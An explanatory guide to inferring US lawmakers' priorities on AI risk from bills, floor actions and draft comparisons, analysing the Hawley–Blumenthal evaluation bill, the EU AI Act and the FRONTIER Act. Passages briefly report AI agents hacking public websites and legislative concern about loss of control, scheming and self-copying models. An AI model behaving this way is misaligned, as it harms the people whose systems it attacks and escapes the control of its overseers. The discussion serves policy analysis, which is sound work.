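# Inferring what legislators prioritize on AI risk from texts, statements and votes

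## What a legislative priority is and where the evidence comes from

A legislative priority is a goal for which a lawmaker will give up something scarce, such as floor time or a favor from a colleague, or make a concession on another subject. Lawmakers seldom rank their own goals in public, and they have reasons to distort the ranking when they do. Lobbyists, reporters, political scientists and forecasters therefore infer priorities from the record, which consists mostly of bills, press releases, speeches, amendments, sponsor lists and votes.

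The US Congress's record on AI risk, meaning the large-scale harm that advanced AI systems might do, consists more of statements than of votes. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, spoke publicly about existential risks from the companies' products. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that new bipartisan efforts to regulate AI began within a week. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, signaled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess. Legislators made many statements about AI that month, but there was no floor vote on a bill to regulate the most capable models.

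### Position, priority and enactment

Forecasters tend to confuse a legislator's positions, the legislator's priorities, and what will become law. A position is what the legislator would support if forced to choose. A priority is something he or she will give up other things to get. Enactment also depends on a few hundred other people.

Suppose a senator, Hall, supports a bill that would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. When a reporter asks, she truthfully says she would vote for it. Then her committee chair offers her room for one bill at the next markup, the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on bills. She picks her rural broadband bill. Eight months later, the negotiators on the annual defense bill add a testing rule for their own reasons, and it becomes law without Hall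 having done anything to help pass it.

At the start, a forecaster could reasonably have put 95 percent on Hall voting yes, 10 percent on her giving up the broadband slot for AI testing, and 25 percent on a testing rule becoming law in that Congress. These estimates are consistent with one another. The forecaster would be wrong to raise the second and third because of evidence that supports only the first.

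Real senators show the same spread. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that on September 14, 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the next day he asked aloud whether the AI bill he was writing with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, would get "any traction", and that his deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution far enough along to get a vote. So Thune favored guardrails and had put some of his own effort into a draft, but he was not yet promising it time on the Senate schedule, which he largely controls. Several senators also told Roll Call that the Republican policy lunch that day had not gone into AI regulation in any depth. This is a small piece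 of evidence, but it indicates priority better than most quotations do, because senators at a closed lunch have no public to impress.

### The paper trail of a bill

Evidence of a legislator's priorities can appear before a bill is introduced. Members and their staff settle on an aim, bargain with other offices and often circulate a discussion draft, an unnumbered text on which they want comments. Much of this stays private. In late September 2026, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A count of introduced bills would have missed this effort.

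*Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the later stages. Members and staff typically take their proposal to their chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan attorneys help turn it into statutory language. A bill's exact wording may therefore come from an attorney, though the member chooses what the bill requires. Staff usually write the accompanying press release. The sponsor may also send a "Dear Colleague" letter asking other members to cosponsor the bill. Only members can introduce bills, though they occasionally do so at the president's request. Each bill gets a number when it is introduced.

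The Speaker then refers a House bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. In the Senate, a bill nearly always goes to one committee. Most bills get no further than committee. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, had 27 entries under civil liberties and consumer protection on August 3, 2026. Of these, 25 were listed as "Introduced", one had passed the Senate, and one had become law. The last was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent.

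If the committee's chair is interested, the committee may hold a hearing, which produces written testimony from the witnesses and members' questions to them. A markup matters more, because committees rarely hold one unless they expect a majority to approve the result, so a scheduled markup is decent evidence that someone has already counted votes. The chair normally chooses the text for the markup, either a bill already before the committee or a new draft. After approval, the committee often issues a report that explains each provision and includes any recorded votes and a cost estimate. The report gives the committee's account of the bill, and the original sponsor may not agree with all of it.

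Floor action in each chamber produces a record of speeches, amendments and sometimes recorded votes, though members also settle many questions by voice vote. Both chambers must then approve identical text, which they reach by trading amendments or by appointing a conference committee, whose negotiators come mainly from the committees that handled the bill. Once Congress sends the president a bill, the president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it.

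Members of Congress get many measures into law by attaching them to a must-pass bill, which is one that Congress passes almost every year, such as the defense authorization act. In 2026, senators sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A provision attached this way may never get a hearing or a vote of its own. Trackers can still list the original bill as "Introduced" after its substance has become law, so a sponsor whose bill appears to have failed may have got what he or she wanted.

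### Who decides what gets a vote

A sponsor controls the text of a bill at introduction but has very little control afterward. The committee chair decides which bills get a hearing or a markup. In the House, majority-party leaders then choose which bills reach the floor. They can bring up a bill quickly under suspension of the rules, which allows no floor amendments and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Otherwise they go through the Rules Committee, which writes the terms of debate for each bill and usually decides which amendments members may offer. The majority party has nine seats on that committee and the minority has four.

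The Senate majority leader has weaker tools, but in practice only the leader, or a senator acting at the leader's behest, can get the Senate to take up a bill, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Even then, ending debate usually takes 60 votes, three-fifths of the Senate. On March 5, for example, a motion to end debate on whether to take up one measure failed despite a 51 to 45 majority in favor (U.S. Senate, 2026).

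Much Senate business avoids this by unanimous consent, under which a bill passes without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Party leaders first contact every office, partly through an automated telephone "hotline", and treat a bill as cleared if nobody reports opposition. The Congressional Research Service describes this routine in a memo on how the Senate disposes of measures. A senator who wants to stop a bill early can place a hold, a private notice to the leaders that he or she would object. On the same day in March, the Senate passed a children's online privacy bill by unanimous consent. An analyst learns from this only that no senator cared enough to stop the bill.

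An objection is more informative, within limits. On September 29, 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill would have required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked it by objecting. Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also said he was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with Thune and Klobuchar. His objection is good evidence that he would not accept Warner's text, but poor evidence that he wanted no law at all. Warner's bill did not yet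 have a number, and asking to pass such a bill takes a few minutes and has little chance of success. His request may have been partly meant to put an opponent on record, as with a messaging bill, which members bring forward mainly to show a position. Most other senators left no record of their views.

Congressional leaders may be the only reason a bill gets no vote. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill that would set up an Energy Department program to test advanced AI, including for loss of control. Solender reported that they wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 to press for a vote. Two weeks later, Hawley argued in an op-ed for mandatory testing before deployment. Without a vote, his voting record on AI testing would still be blank, and a dataset built on roll calls would give him the same score as a senator who had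 never thought about the subject.

Leaders have their own constraints. Congress rarely overrides a veto, so it usually has to accommodate the president, and President Trump was calling the warnings about AI a hoax. A leader who declines to schedule a bill may be protecting colleagues from a hard vote, or may doubt that the president would sign it. The bills that leaders do schedule are easier to interpret. That same month, Republican leaders tried to get a House-passed bill through the Senate that was meant to shield Americans from energy costs linked to data centers, and Democrats blocked it as too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). Leaders gave floor time to electricity costs ahead of frontier models, which suggests they thought their voters felt those costs more.

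Senators who don't control the schedule can still try to force a vote on a subject the leaders would rather skip, an option House members mostly lack. Senate rules generally let senators propose amendments unrelated to the bill under debate. Doing so uses up goodwill, and leaders have ways to block such amendments. But if a senator has had several chances to propose one and has never tried, the missing vote is some evidence of the senator's priorities as well as the leaders'.

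### What members gain from the record

Legislators know that others read what they write and say. In *Congress* (1974), the standard account of what they want from those readers, the political scientist David Mayhew assumes that members want reelection and sorts what they do to get it into advertising, credit claiming and position taking.

Advertising spreads a member's name in a favorable light with little or no issue content. Mayhew's examples include newsletters and letters of condolence. Credit claiming means acting so that people believe the member personally caused the government to do something they like. A member can do this well with a dam in the district but badly with a large national policy, because hundreds of other members also contributed to the policy and voters cannot check the claim. Position taking is a public statement of judgment on something that political actors care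 about, and a roll-call vote counts as one. Mayhew describes the member in this role as "a speaker rather than a doer", since the reward comes for the statement, whether or not anything follows.

By this logic, AI risk should draw a lot of position taking but little credit claiming before the general public, because it is very hard to take credit for a catastrophe that did not happen. But Mayhew allows that members can believably claim credit for specialized work, such as blocking a bill in subcommittee or adding an amendment in committee, when the audience is small and well informed, as AI companies and safety groups are. A newsletter to these groups that claims credit for changing one definition in a bill may therefore be better evidence of effort than a speech about human extinction.

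Members can sincerely believe statements that help them politically, and some have no election ahead of them. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, publicly rejected Trump's "hoax" label while saying that regulation should start with the industry. Because he was not running again, he had less reason than most to adjust either position to please voters.

*Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, presents evidence that legislators who claim credit more often are more effective, and that survey respondents believe such claims and respond well to them, although few people hear them. Frequent credit claiming is therefore a modest sign of real work, but it does not show whether that work was on AI.

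*Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, by Highton and Rocca, points out that research on position taking has mainly studied roll-call votes because members cast them regularly. Leaders schedule few votes on AI safety, so an analyst has to rely on the other kinds of evidence. The costs in the table are typical, but a vote that carries little political risk for most members can be very risky for someone breaking with the party.

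| Evidence | Main audience | Cost to the legislator | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, speech or op-ed | Voters, reporters, interest groups | Very low | Position |
| Claim of credit | Home voters, interest groups | Low, with some risk of exposure if false | Priority, weakly |
| Findings section of a bill (facts and reasons, no duties) | Reporters, advocates, colleagues | Low | Position |
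| Operative clauses (duties, powers, penalties) | Colleagues, agencies, affected companies | Low at introduction, rising as opponents organize | Position; priority if the sponsor defends them in bargaining |
| Sponsorship | Colleagues, interest groups | Staff time for the sponsor, almost nothing for a cosponsor | Position |
| Unanimous consent request or objection | Reporters, the other party | Minutes of floor time; an objector may also lose goodwill | Position; an objection also bears on enactment |
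| Amendment | Colleagues, party leaders | Preparation, and friction with leaders if unwelcome | Position and priority |
| Markup | Committee members, lobbyists | Committee time that other bills lose | The chair's priority; enactment |
| Roll-call vote | Voters, interest groups, party leaders | Low with the party, high against it | Position |
| Concession made to get a clause into a must-pass bill | Other negotiators | High: the member gives up something else | Priority and enactment |

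## Reading a bill: findings against the clauses that bind

The opening lines of a bill are easy to quote and easy to write. Congress mostly uses them for findings, which state facts and reasons for acting, and purposes, which state what a law should achieve. In the Affordable Care Act, for example, Congress found that only six states spent at least half of their Medicaid long-term care money for elderly and disabled people on care at home or in the community. Some bills also have a "sense of Congress" provision, which expresses an opinion or a wish. None of this text orders anyone to do anything on its own, unlike the operative clauses, which create duties, powers, penalties, budgets and prohibitions.

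Findings and purposes are common in enacted laws, especially long ones. In *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes*, Shobe (2019) counted 6,680 laws that Congress passed between 1985 and 2011, of which 1,411 (21 percent) had findings, purposes or both. Among the 751 laws of at least twenty pages, the share was 63 percent. Shobe saw no clear trend over the period. The count leaves out bills that failed, so a forecaster cannot use it to tell whether bills with findings are more likely to pass.

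### Who writes the opening, and when

The attorneys in the two Offices of the Legislative Counsel try to keep findings out of bills. The House office's drafting manual advises them to steer members toward putting findings in a committee report instead, and to ask for a draft if the member insists. The Senate manual gives similar advice but allows that findings "may be used by a client to convey policy". Shobe concludes that political staff, who work closely with members, write nearly all findings and purposes. That is probably right, but the evidence is partly indirect, since the manuals date from the 1990s and describe what the attorneys are supposed to do.

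Different people write the rest of a bill. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 congressional counsels in 2011 and 2012. The counsels came from 26 committees and the Legislative Counsel offices, and were split about evenly by party, by chamber, and between majority and minority offices. They said that nonpartisan attorneys write much of the statutory text, while the staff most accountable to members write the legislative history, meaning committee reports and other records that Congress produces but does not enact. Respondents from both parties ranked legislative history as the most important guide to a law's meaning after the text itself. Part II of the study (Bressman and Gluck, 2014) adds that members and senior staff tend to strike deals in bullet points or rough outlines, which the attorneys then turn into clauses.

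Gluck and Bressman did not ask about findings, and Shobe thinks this leaves their account incomplete. Findings are statutory text that political staff write in plain language and place at the start of a bill, where a busy member might read them. If Shobe is right, findings are closer to the sponsor's own voice than most of the clauses that follow. But the sponsor still decides what those clauses do, even when someone else chooses the wording.

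The survey's respondents knew that courts assume every word in a statute adds meaning, but they said they do not draft that way, partly because they add redundant words to satisfy political stakeholders. They do not consult dictionaries either. A single odd word is therefore weak evidence of strategy.

Staff usually write findings early, and the findings can survive for years. The Prevent All Cigarette Trafficking Act became law in 2010 with findings that used 2005 figures, because staff had copied them from a 2006 bill. Findings can also change before a bill becomes law. The 2007 version of the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, on pay discrimination, had three of the four findings that later became law, and a House committee added the fourth. Before treating a finding as evidence of what a sponsor thinks now, an analyst should look for the first bill in which it appeared.

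### Rhetoric or law

Many lawyers treat findings as rhetoric. The Supreme Court has called enacted findings and purposes irrelevant where the operative text is clear. Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, in their treatise on legal interpretation, doubted that a legislator who liked everything a bill did would vote against it because of its preamble. So a yes vote on a bill is very weak evidence that the member agrees with its findings.

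Shobe replies that both chambers vote on findings and the president signs them, so they are as much law as any other section. Judges commonly say they read a statute as a whole, and under that rule they cannot call one clause clear until they have read the rest, including the findings. Shobe also thinks findings are harder to abuse than committee reports, because a staff member cannot easily hide a distortion in plain language on the first page. He accepts that a court must not use a finding to give other words a meaning they cannot bear.

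Courts have been inconsistent in how much weight they give findings. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled against two would-be pilots partly because Congress had found in the Americans with Disabilities Act that some 43 million Americans had disabilities. The Court reasoned that the number would have been much larger if Congress had meant to include everyone whose poor eyesight can be corrected with glasses. In 2008 Congress rejected that reading and changed the findings. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Court relied partly on findings to preserve insurance subsidies under the Affordable Care Act. But in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the majority ignored an enacted purpose that favored compensation for "any damages" and ruled that the Privacy Act did not cover emotional distress.

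Scholars disagree about how courts use enacted findings and purposes. Shobe finds that courts seldom use them to interpret statutes and have no coherent theory for doing so. Stack, in *The Enacted Purposes Canon*, argues that the Supreme Court has relied on enacted purposes for so long that lawyers should recognize the practice as a rule of interpretation. Stack adds that courts can use the rule to stop an agency from reading a statute against its stated purposes, which matters most when a president dislikes the law. Manning (2015) doubts that Congress has a single intent for judges to find, and concludes that the Gluck and Bressman survey, though illuminating, does not remove that doubt.

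A "sense of Congress" provision carries less weight than a finding. Shobe leaves these provisions out of his argument because they mostly express wishes, but courts sometimes give them weight. In a 1990 farm law, Congress urged the Secretary of Agriculture to repeal a regulation, and in 1994 a federal appeals court called the provision and its accompanying findings "highly persuasive, albeit not per se binding".

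All of this concerns laws that Congress has enacted. The findings in a bill that is never enacted have no legal force.

### A checklist for operative clauses

An analyst can learn what a bill would do by skipping the opening and checking ten things. Any of them can weaken a bill that sounds strong, whether or not the drafter intended it.

| Clause | How it can empty the bill |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | A narrow definition leaves out subsidiaries, foreign firms or companies that modify someone else's model. |
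| What they must do | Verbs such as "consider" and "encourage" create no duty. A company may have to publish a safety plan without having to follow it. |
| Threshold | A limit above every existing model covers nobody. A fixed limit misses later models that reach the same ability with less computing power. |
| Deadline | Without a date, an agency can put off a rule for years. |
| Enforcer | If the bill gives nobody the job of finding violations, companies can ignore it. |
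| Penalty | A duty without a penalty is close to advice, and a low cap turns the penalty into a fee. |
| Money | Congress can create a program in one law and never fund it in another. |
| Exceptions | A phrase such as "to the extent feasible", or a broad waiver, can swallow the rule. |
| Sunset | The law can expire before companies build the systems it is meant to control. |
| Effect on state law | Federal law can override (preempt) strict state rules and put weaker ones in their place. |

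Interest groups read bills in this way too. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups made three main demands of any federal AI framework: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. The third demand matters because a bill that overrides state laws can score well on the other nine items and still leave the country with less regulation than before. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes this kind of trade in a Senate draft that would have put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws.

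### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, line by line

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced this bill, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a developer must take part in an Energy Department evaluation program and hand over information on request, and may not release a model unless it is doing both. The text has no safety criteria and no approval step, contrary to two press accounts. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met "required safety criteria", and the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) described a process of "testing and approval".

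The bill has no findings section. It opens with a "sense of Congress" statement and three purposes. The table pairs each part of that opening with the clause that carries it out.

| Opening (section 2) | Clause that carries it out | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses risks to national security | The department tests how likely a model is to involve a risk of weaponization by foreign adversaries or terrorists | Any power to stop a model that tests badly |
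| AI poses risks to public safety | The same tests cover loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure | The same power, and any duty on companies to report real incidents |
| AI poses risks to economic competitiveness | None; the nearest clauses mention "economic competition" | Any measure of how the country fares against others |
| AI poses risks to civil liberties and to labor and other markets | The tests cover "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and labor markets, and the department's plan must evaluate these threats | Any duty on companies to prevent the harm |
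| AI is advancing toward human-level ability | The department studies whether AI could reach superintelligence and drafts options, including nationalization | Any limit on building it |
| The country must have a secure testing program | The department sets one up within 90 days | Money, and rules for protecting the material that companies hand over |
| Purpose: give Congress data and lessons for oversight | A detailed plan within 360 days, with yearly updates | Very little |
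| Purpose: base regulatory decisions on testing | The plan must draw on test results | Any rule that binds Congress or an agency to use them |
| Purpose: enable Congress to safeguard citizens | None directly | A second law |

The closest match is the purpose of informing Congress, which fairly summarizes the bill, since its main product is a recommendation. Some of the gaps may be accidents. Competitiveness usually means how a country does against other countries, while competition means rivalry among firms, but nobody may have noticed the difference, given what drafters told Gluck and Bressman about dictionaries. The clause on "erosion" joins civil liberties, competition *and* labor markets, so a literal reader could take it to require that all three erode together. Drafters could fix that by changing "and" to "or".

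The opening also gives no hint of the bill's strongest powers. Section 4 lets the Energy Secretary demand a model's code, training data and weights, which are the learned numbers that make the model work and are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Someone who read only section 2 would expect a research program and would be surprised by how hard companies might fight it.

The bill is uneven on the ten items of the checklist. Its scope is broad, covering anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced AI system for use in commerce, and explicitly including the release of open-source models. The threshold for an advanced system is 10^26 computing operations in training. The Secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution, which amounts to passing another law. The sponsors seem to have known that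 a fixed threshold would become outdated, but they left the problem to the department's plan, which must address improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

Companies must "participate in the program" and provide materials on request. The bill does not define participation, and the department is to "offer" testing. On a plain reading, a company could cooperate fully, get a terrible report and release the model the next day. The bill also sets no deadline for the department to finish testing, and it has nothing like the 45-day access period in Mark Warner's bill. A smaller problem is that the ban on release has no effective date of its own, so it would apparently begin on the day of enactment, up to 90 days before there was a program to join.

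The penalty is a fine of at least $1 million per day, with no maximum. A year of violation would cost at least $365 million, which would be serious for a small company but tolerable for the largest. The bill does not name the agency that would bring a case, so the work would presumably fall to the Justice Department. It also provides no funding, although it calls for testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers. The department running the tests would have to take the money from other work or wait for Congress to provide it. The bill does not exempt small firms, universities or defense work. The closest thing to an exception for companies is that the department must arrange independent outside assessments only "to the extent feasible". Bills often acquire exemptions as opponents bargain for them, so their absence here may mean that little bargaining had happened.

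The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The sunset clause does not mention the duties in section 4, but the ban on release would probably lapse too, because a company cannot take part in a program that no longer exists. The bill does not mention state law. Gluck and Bressman found that drafters know the judicial presumption against preemption and draft with it in mind, so the omission is a reasonable sign that the sponsors did not mean to displace state rules. On the coalition's three demands, the bill leaves states alone, has no binding standards, and makes independent review optional in practice.

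Readers with different sympathies disagree about how strong these provisions are. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the Energy Department no power to regulate developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by a fine makes it a regulatory scheme in practice, and one "certain to morph" into an active one. The argument has some merit, because the Secretary may request whatever is "necessary to carry out the program", and a model cannot go on sale while a request is outstanding. The bill's strength therefore depends heavily on who runs the department, since a hostile Secretary could delay a release for a long time with repeated requests and a friendly one could ask for nothing.

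The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill for taking superintelligence seriously but lists three gaps: it does not require disclosure before training, it does not cover models that a company uses only internally, and it leaves out international agreements. The point about internal use is clearly right, because the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". The point about training is less certain. The bill does not require companies to disclose anything until asked, but its definition of a covered developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the Secretary might be able to request information at that stage. The definition of an advanced system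 points the other way, because it covers only a system that *was* trained above the threshold.

When the two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, this 2025 text was still the bill in question, according to Solender.

### Recitals and articles in the EU AI Act

European Union regulations separate reasons from binding rules more strictly, putting reasons in recitals at the start and rules in the articles that follow. The EU treaties require lawmakers to state reasons, so every regulation has recitals, and an analyst can infer nothing from their presence alone. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble, which contains the recitals, has no binding force and cannot justify a departure from the articles.

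The AI Act of 2024 has 180 recitals and 113 articles. Recital 110 describes the dangers lawmakers saw in the most capable general-purpose models, including help with chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and problems controlling systems that do not follow human intent. The binding definition of "systemic risk", in Article 3, is much more general. It covers risks specific to the most capable models that have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold.

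Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 93 lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set the duties to start in August 2025 and the fines in August 2026.

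The AI Act mentions loss of control in recital 110 but not in the definition or the duties, so quoting the recital as a legal duty would overstate the Act. The recital was still a good guide to the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which experts wrote in 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess the risk of loss of control. The American bill's definitions describe loss of control and "scheming behavior" in detail, but no clause obliges a company to prevent either one.

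### What an opening can predict

Findings and similar text are most useful for predicting how a sponsor will argue. The opening of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists national security, civil liberties and labor markets. The first paragraph of the press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), lists the same three and does not mention superintelligence. But sponsors can change their framing while the bill's text stays the same. A year later, the senators' letter to congressional leaders opened with AI agents that had hacked public websites.

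Findings can also indicate the coalition a sponsor hopes to build. In a bill about loss of control, for example, a finding on labor markets gives unions and populists a reason to look at the bill. Findings that survive negotiation are better evidence, because enough members had to tolerate them. The Violence Against Women Act passed with narrower findings than earlier versions. A panel of appeals judges thought Congress had only wanted to avoid cluttering the legal code, but Shobe thinks it more likely that members disagreed about the omitted findings.

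The third use of findings is in court. Judges regularly look at them when someone challenges a law as unconstitutional, and Congress tends to add them when it expects such a challenge. AI developers might well contest a law that forces them to hand over their weights. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give its defenders only a general statement of opinion, with no facts about particular harms. A law can be valid without findings, but a sponsor who expected the bill to pass and face a lawsuit would have a reason to add some. Detailed findings in a later version would be modest evidence that the sponsors were preparing for enactment.

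A bill's opening findings are nearly useless for most of what a forecaster wants to know. A sponsor can write that AI threatens humanity whether they mean to fight for the bill or just want a headline, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is about equally probable in either case. The absence of findings is just as uninformative, since the Legislative Counsel attorneys advise against them. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broad bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, has no findings and goes straight from its short title to its definitions.

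## Comparing drafts and amendments to see what was traded

The FRONTIER Act has no findings, but the draft it grew out of had some. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft in June 2026. One section would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, and it opened with a finding that the subject required "uniform Federal oversight". Comparing the draft with the July bill shows that the sponsors dropped the finding, narrowed the override and removed its expiry date.

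A single version of a bill shows little about which clauses the sponsor would fight for, but comparing two versions shows more, because somebody usually had a reason for each change. The sponsor probably values a clause that survives several rounds of objections. A clause that disappears at the first objection was probably a low priority, or something the sponsor put in to trade away. This reasoning only works for clauses that somebody attacked. The definition of "model weight" is identical in the June and July versions, most likely because nobody objected to it.

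Some trades are easy to spot. In June 2024 House negotiators released a new draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, reported that they had deleted the whole section on civil rights and algorithms, which civil society groups had prized. The negotiators apparently hoped to win over Republican leaders, but that failed, and the committee canceled its markup a week later. The deletion is good evidence of how much the negotiators wanted a bill, but weak evidence of whether they would get one.

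### Aligning and scoring two versions

The first step is to collect every version of a bill. Congress.gov starts with the introduced text, so an analyst has to look for earlier drafts on members' websites and in law firms' notes to clients. House drafts carry a date and time stamp, which dates the text better than a press release. The June draft is stamped June 2 at 9:26 a.m., and the July bill is stamped July 22 at 10:56 a.m., the day before it was introduced. Both file names begin with "OBERNO", which suggests that the House's attorneys prepared both for Obernolte's office.

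There may also be versions that no outsider saw. The July bill numbers its definitions, but several clauses refer to them by letter. For example, "subsection (l)" refers to the definition of a frontier model, which is twelfth on the list, and l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet. These references evidently come from a version with lettered definitions.

The analyst next cleans the text. House drafts have a number on every line and a file name on every page, and a program that treats these as words will find thousands of false differences. Converting the files to plain text can also turn the same threshold, 10^26 operations, into 1026 in one version and 10×26 in the other, so the program reports a change in the most important number in the bill. The analyst then pairs sections by subject rather than by number, because section 121 of the June draft became section 9 of the July bill.

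A common way to measure overlap is to break each text into overlapping sequences of five words and compute the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sequences the two texts share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. Suppose a revision changes "shall" to "may" in the clause "A developer shall publish a safety plan every year". Each version has nine words and therefore five sequences, three of which contain the changed word. The other two, "publish a safety plan every" and "a safety plan every year", appear in both versions.

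Jaccard similarity = 2 / (5 + 5 − 2) = 2 / 8 = 0.25

Changing one word turned a duty into an option and lowered the score to a quarter. In a bill with 10,000 different sequences, the same edit would leave 9,995 in common out of 10,005, for a score of 0.999. The score can help an analyst find the sections that changed if it is computed separately for each section, but it does not measure how much a change matters.

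Jaccard similarity is also misleading when the texts differ greatly in length. If a committee copies all of a 2,000-sequence bill into a package that totals 20,000 sequences, the score is only 0.1, although the sponsor got every word. Containment, the share of the shorter text's sequences that also occur in the longer one, is a better measure here and equals 1.

Local alignment, a technique biologists use to compare genetic sequences, handles inserted and replaced words better. The program adds points for each matching word, subtracts points for each mismatch or gap, and finds the stretch with the highest total. If a match adds two points and a mismatch subtracts one, the example clause scores 8 × 2 − 1 = 15, while the six unchanged words at its end score only 12. The program therefore returns the whole clause, including the changed word that an analyst wants to see.

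The last step is to read only the changes, starting with the definitions. A clause's effect can change while its wording stays the same, because the sponsors have redefined a term in it. For example, both versions put duties on a "large frontier developer", but the term covers different companies in each.

### Following text from one bill to another

These tools can also show where language from a failed bill was reused. John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp (2015), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, used local alignment to compare the Affordable Care Act with other bills from the 2009–2010 Congress. Bills share a lot of boilerplate, such as standard definitions, so they had to separate those matches from matches in policy content. They found that the law contained language from bills that had officially failed.

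Some of that language came from Republicans, none of whom voted for the final law. Chuck Grassley of Iowa sponsored a bill requiring drug companies to report their payments to doctors. The bill never got its own vote, but its substance became section 6002 of the Affordable Care Act, which he voted against. His bill and his vote together give a fairer picture of what he wanted than either does alone.

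In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and Wilkerson later counted bills that became law as parts of other bills. They found that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

The results from state legislatures are less encouraging. *Strategic failure*, a research poster by d'Urso, compared more than 12,000 state immigration bills from 1990 to 2016, using five-word sequences and Jaccard similarity. Comparing every pair of failed bills would have taken 32 million comparisons, so d'Urso used minhashing, which reduces each bill to 200 numbers. The share of these numbers that two bills have in common estimates their Jaccard similarity. Bills did not often repeat one another's language. Failed bills did so more than passed bills, and language from failed bills seldom appeared in passed ones.

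Two of d'Urso's examples also show how easily an analyst could misread a similarity score. Two Kansas bills from 2015, one enacted and one withdrawn, were 92 percent similar. But both amended the same welfare statute and reprinted parts of it, so some of the shared text was already law. Arizona's 2010 immigration law and a Rhode Island bill that died in committee were 52 percent similar, but the score would be the same whichever state had copied the other.

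The June AI draft incorporated text from several bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). One of them, a long-standing bill, would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, a permanent basis in law.

Another clause, which protected licensed AI auditors from lawsuits, borrowed from a less closely related law. It required anyone suing an auditor to describe misconduct relating to a "covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the victim. That wording comes from a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other countermeasures from lawsuits. The July bill does not have this requirement. A program comparing the drafts would record the deletion as a concession to plaintiffs, but somebody had probably just noticed the mistake.

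### The FRONTIER Act from June to July

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had four titles, on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described the bill as turning one part of the draft into legislation.

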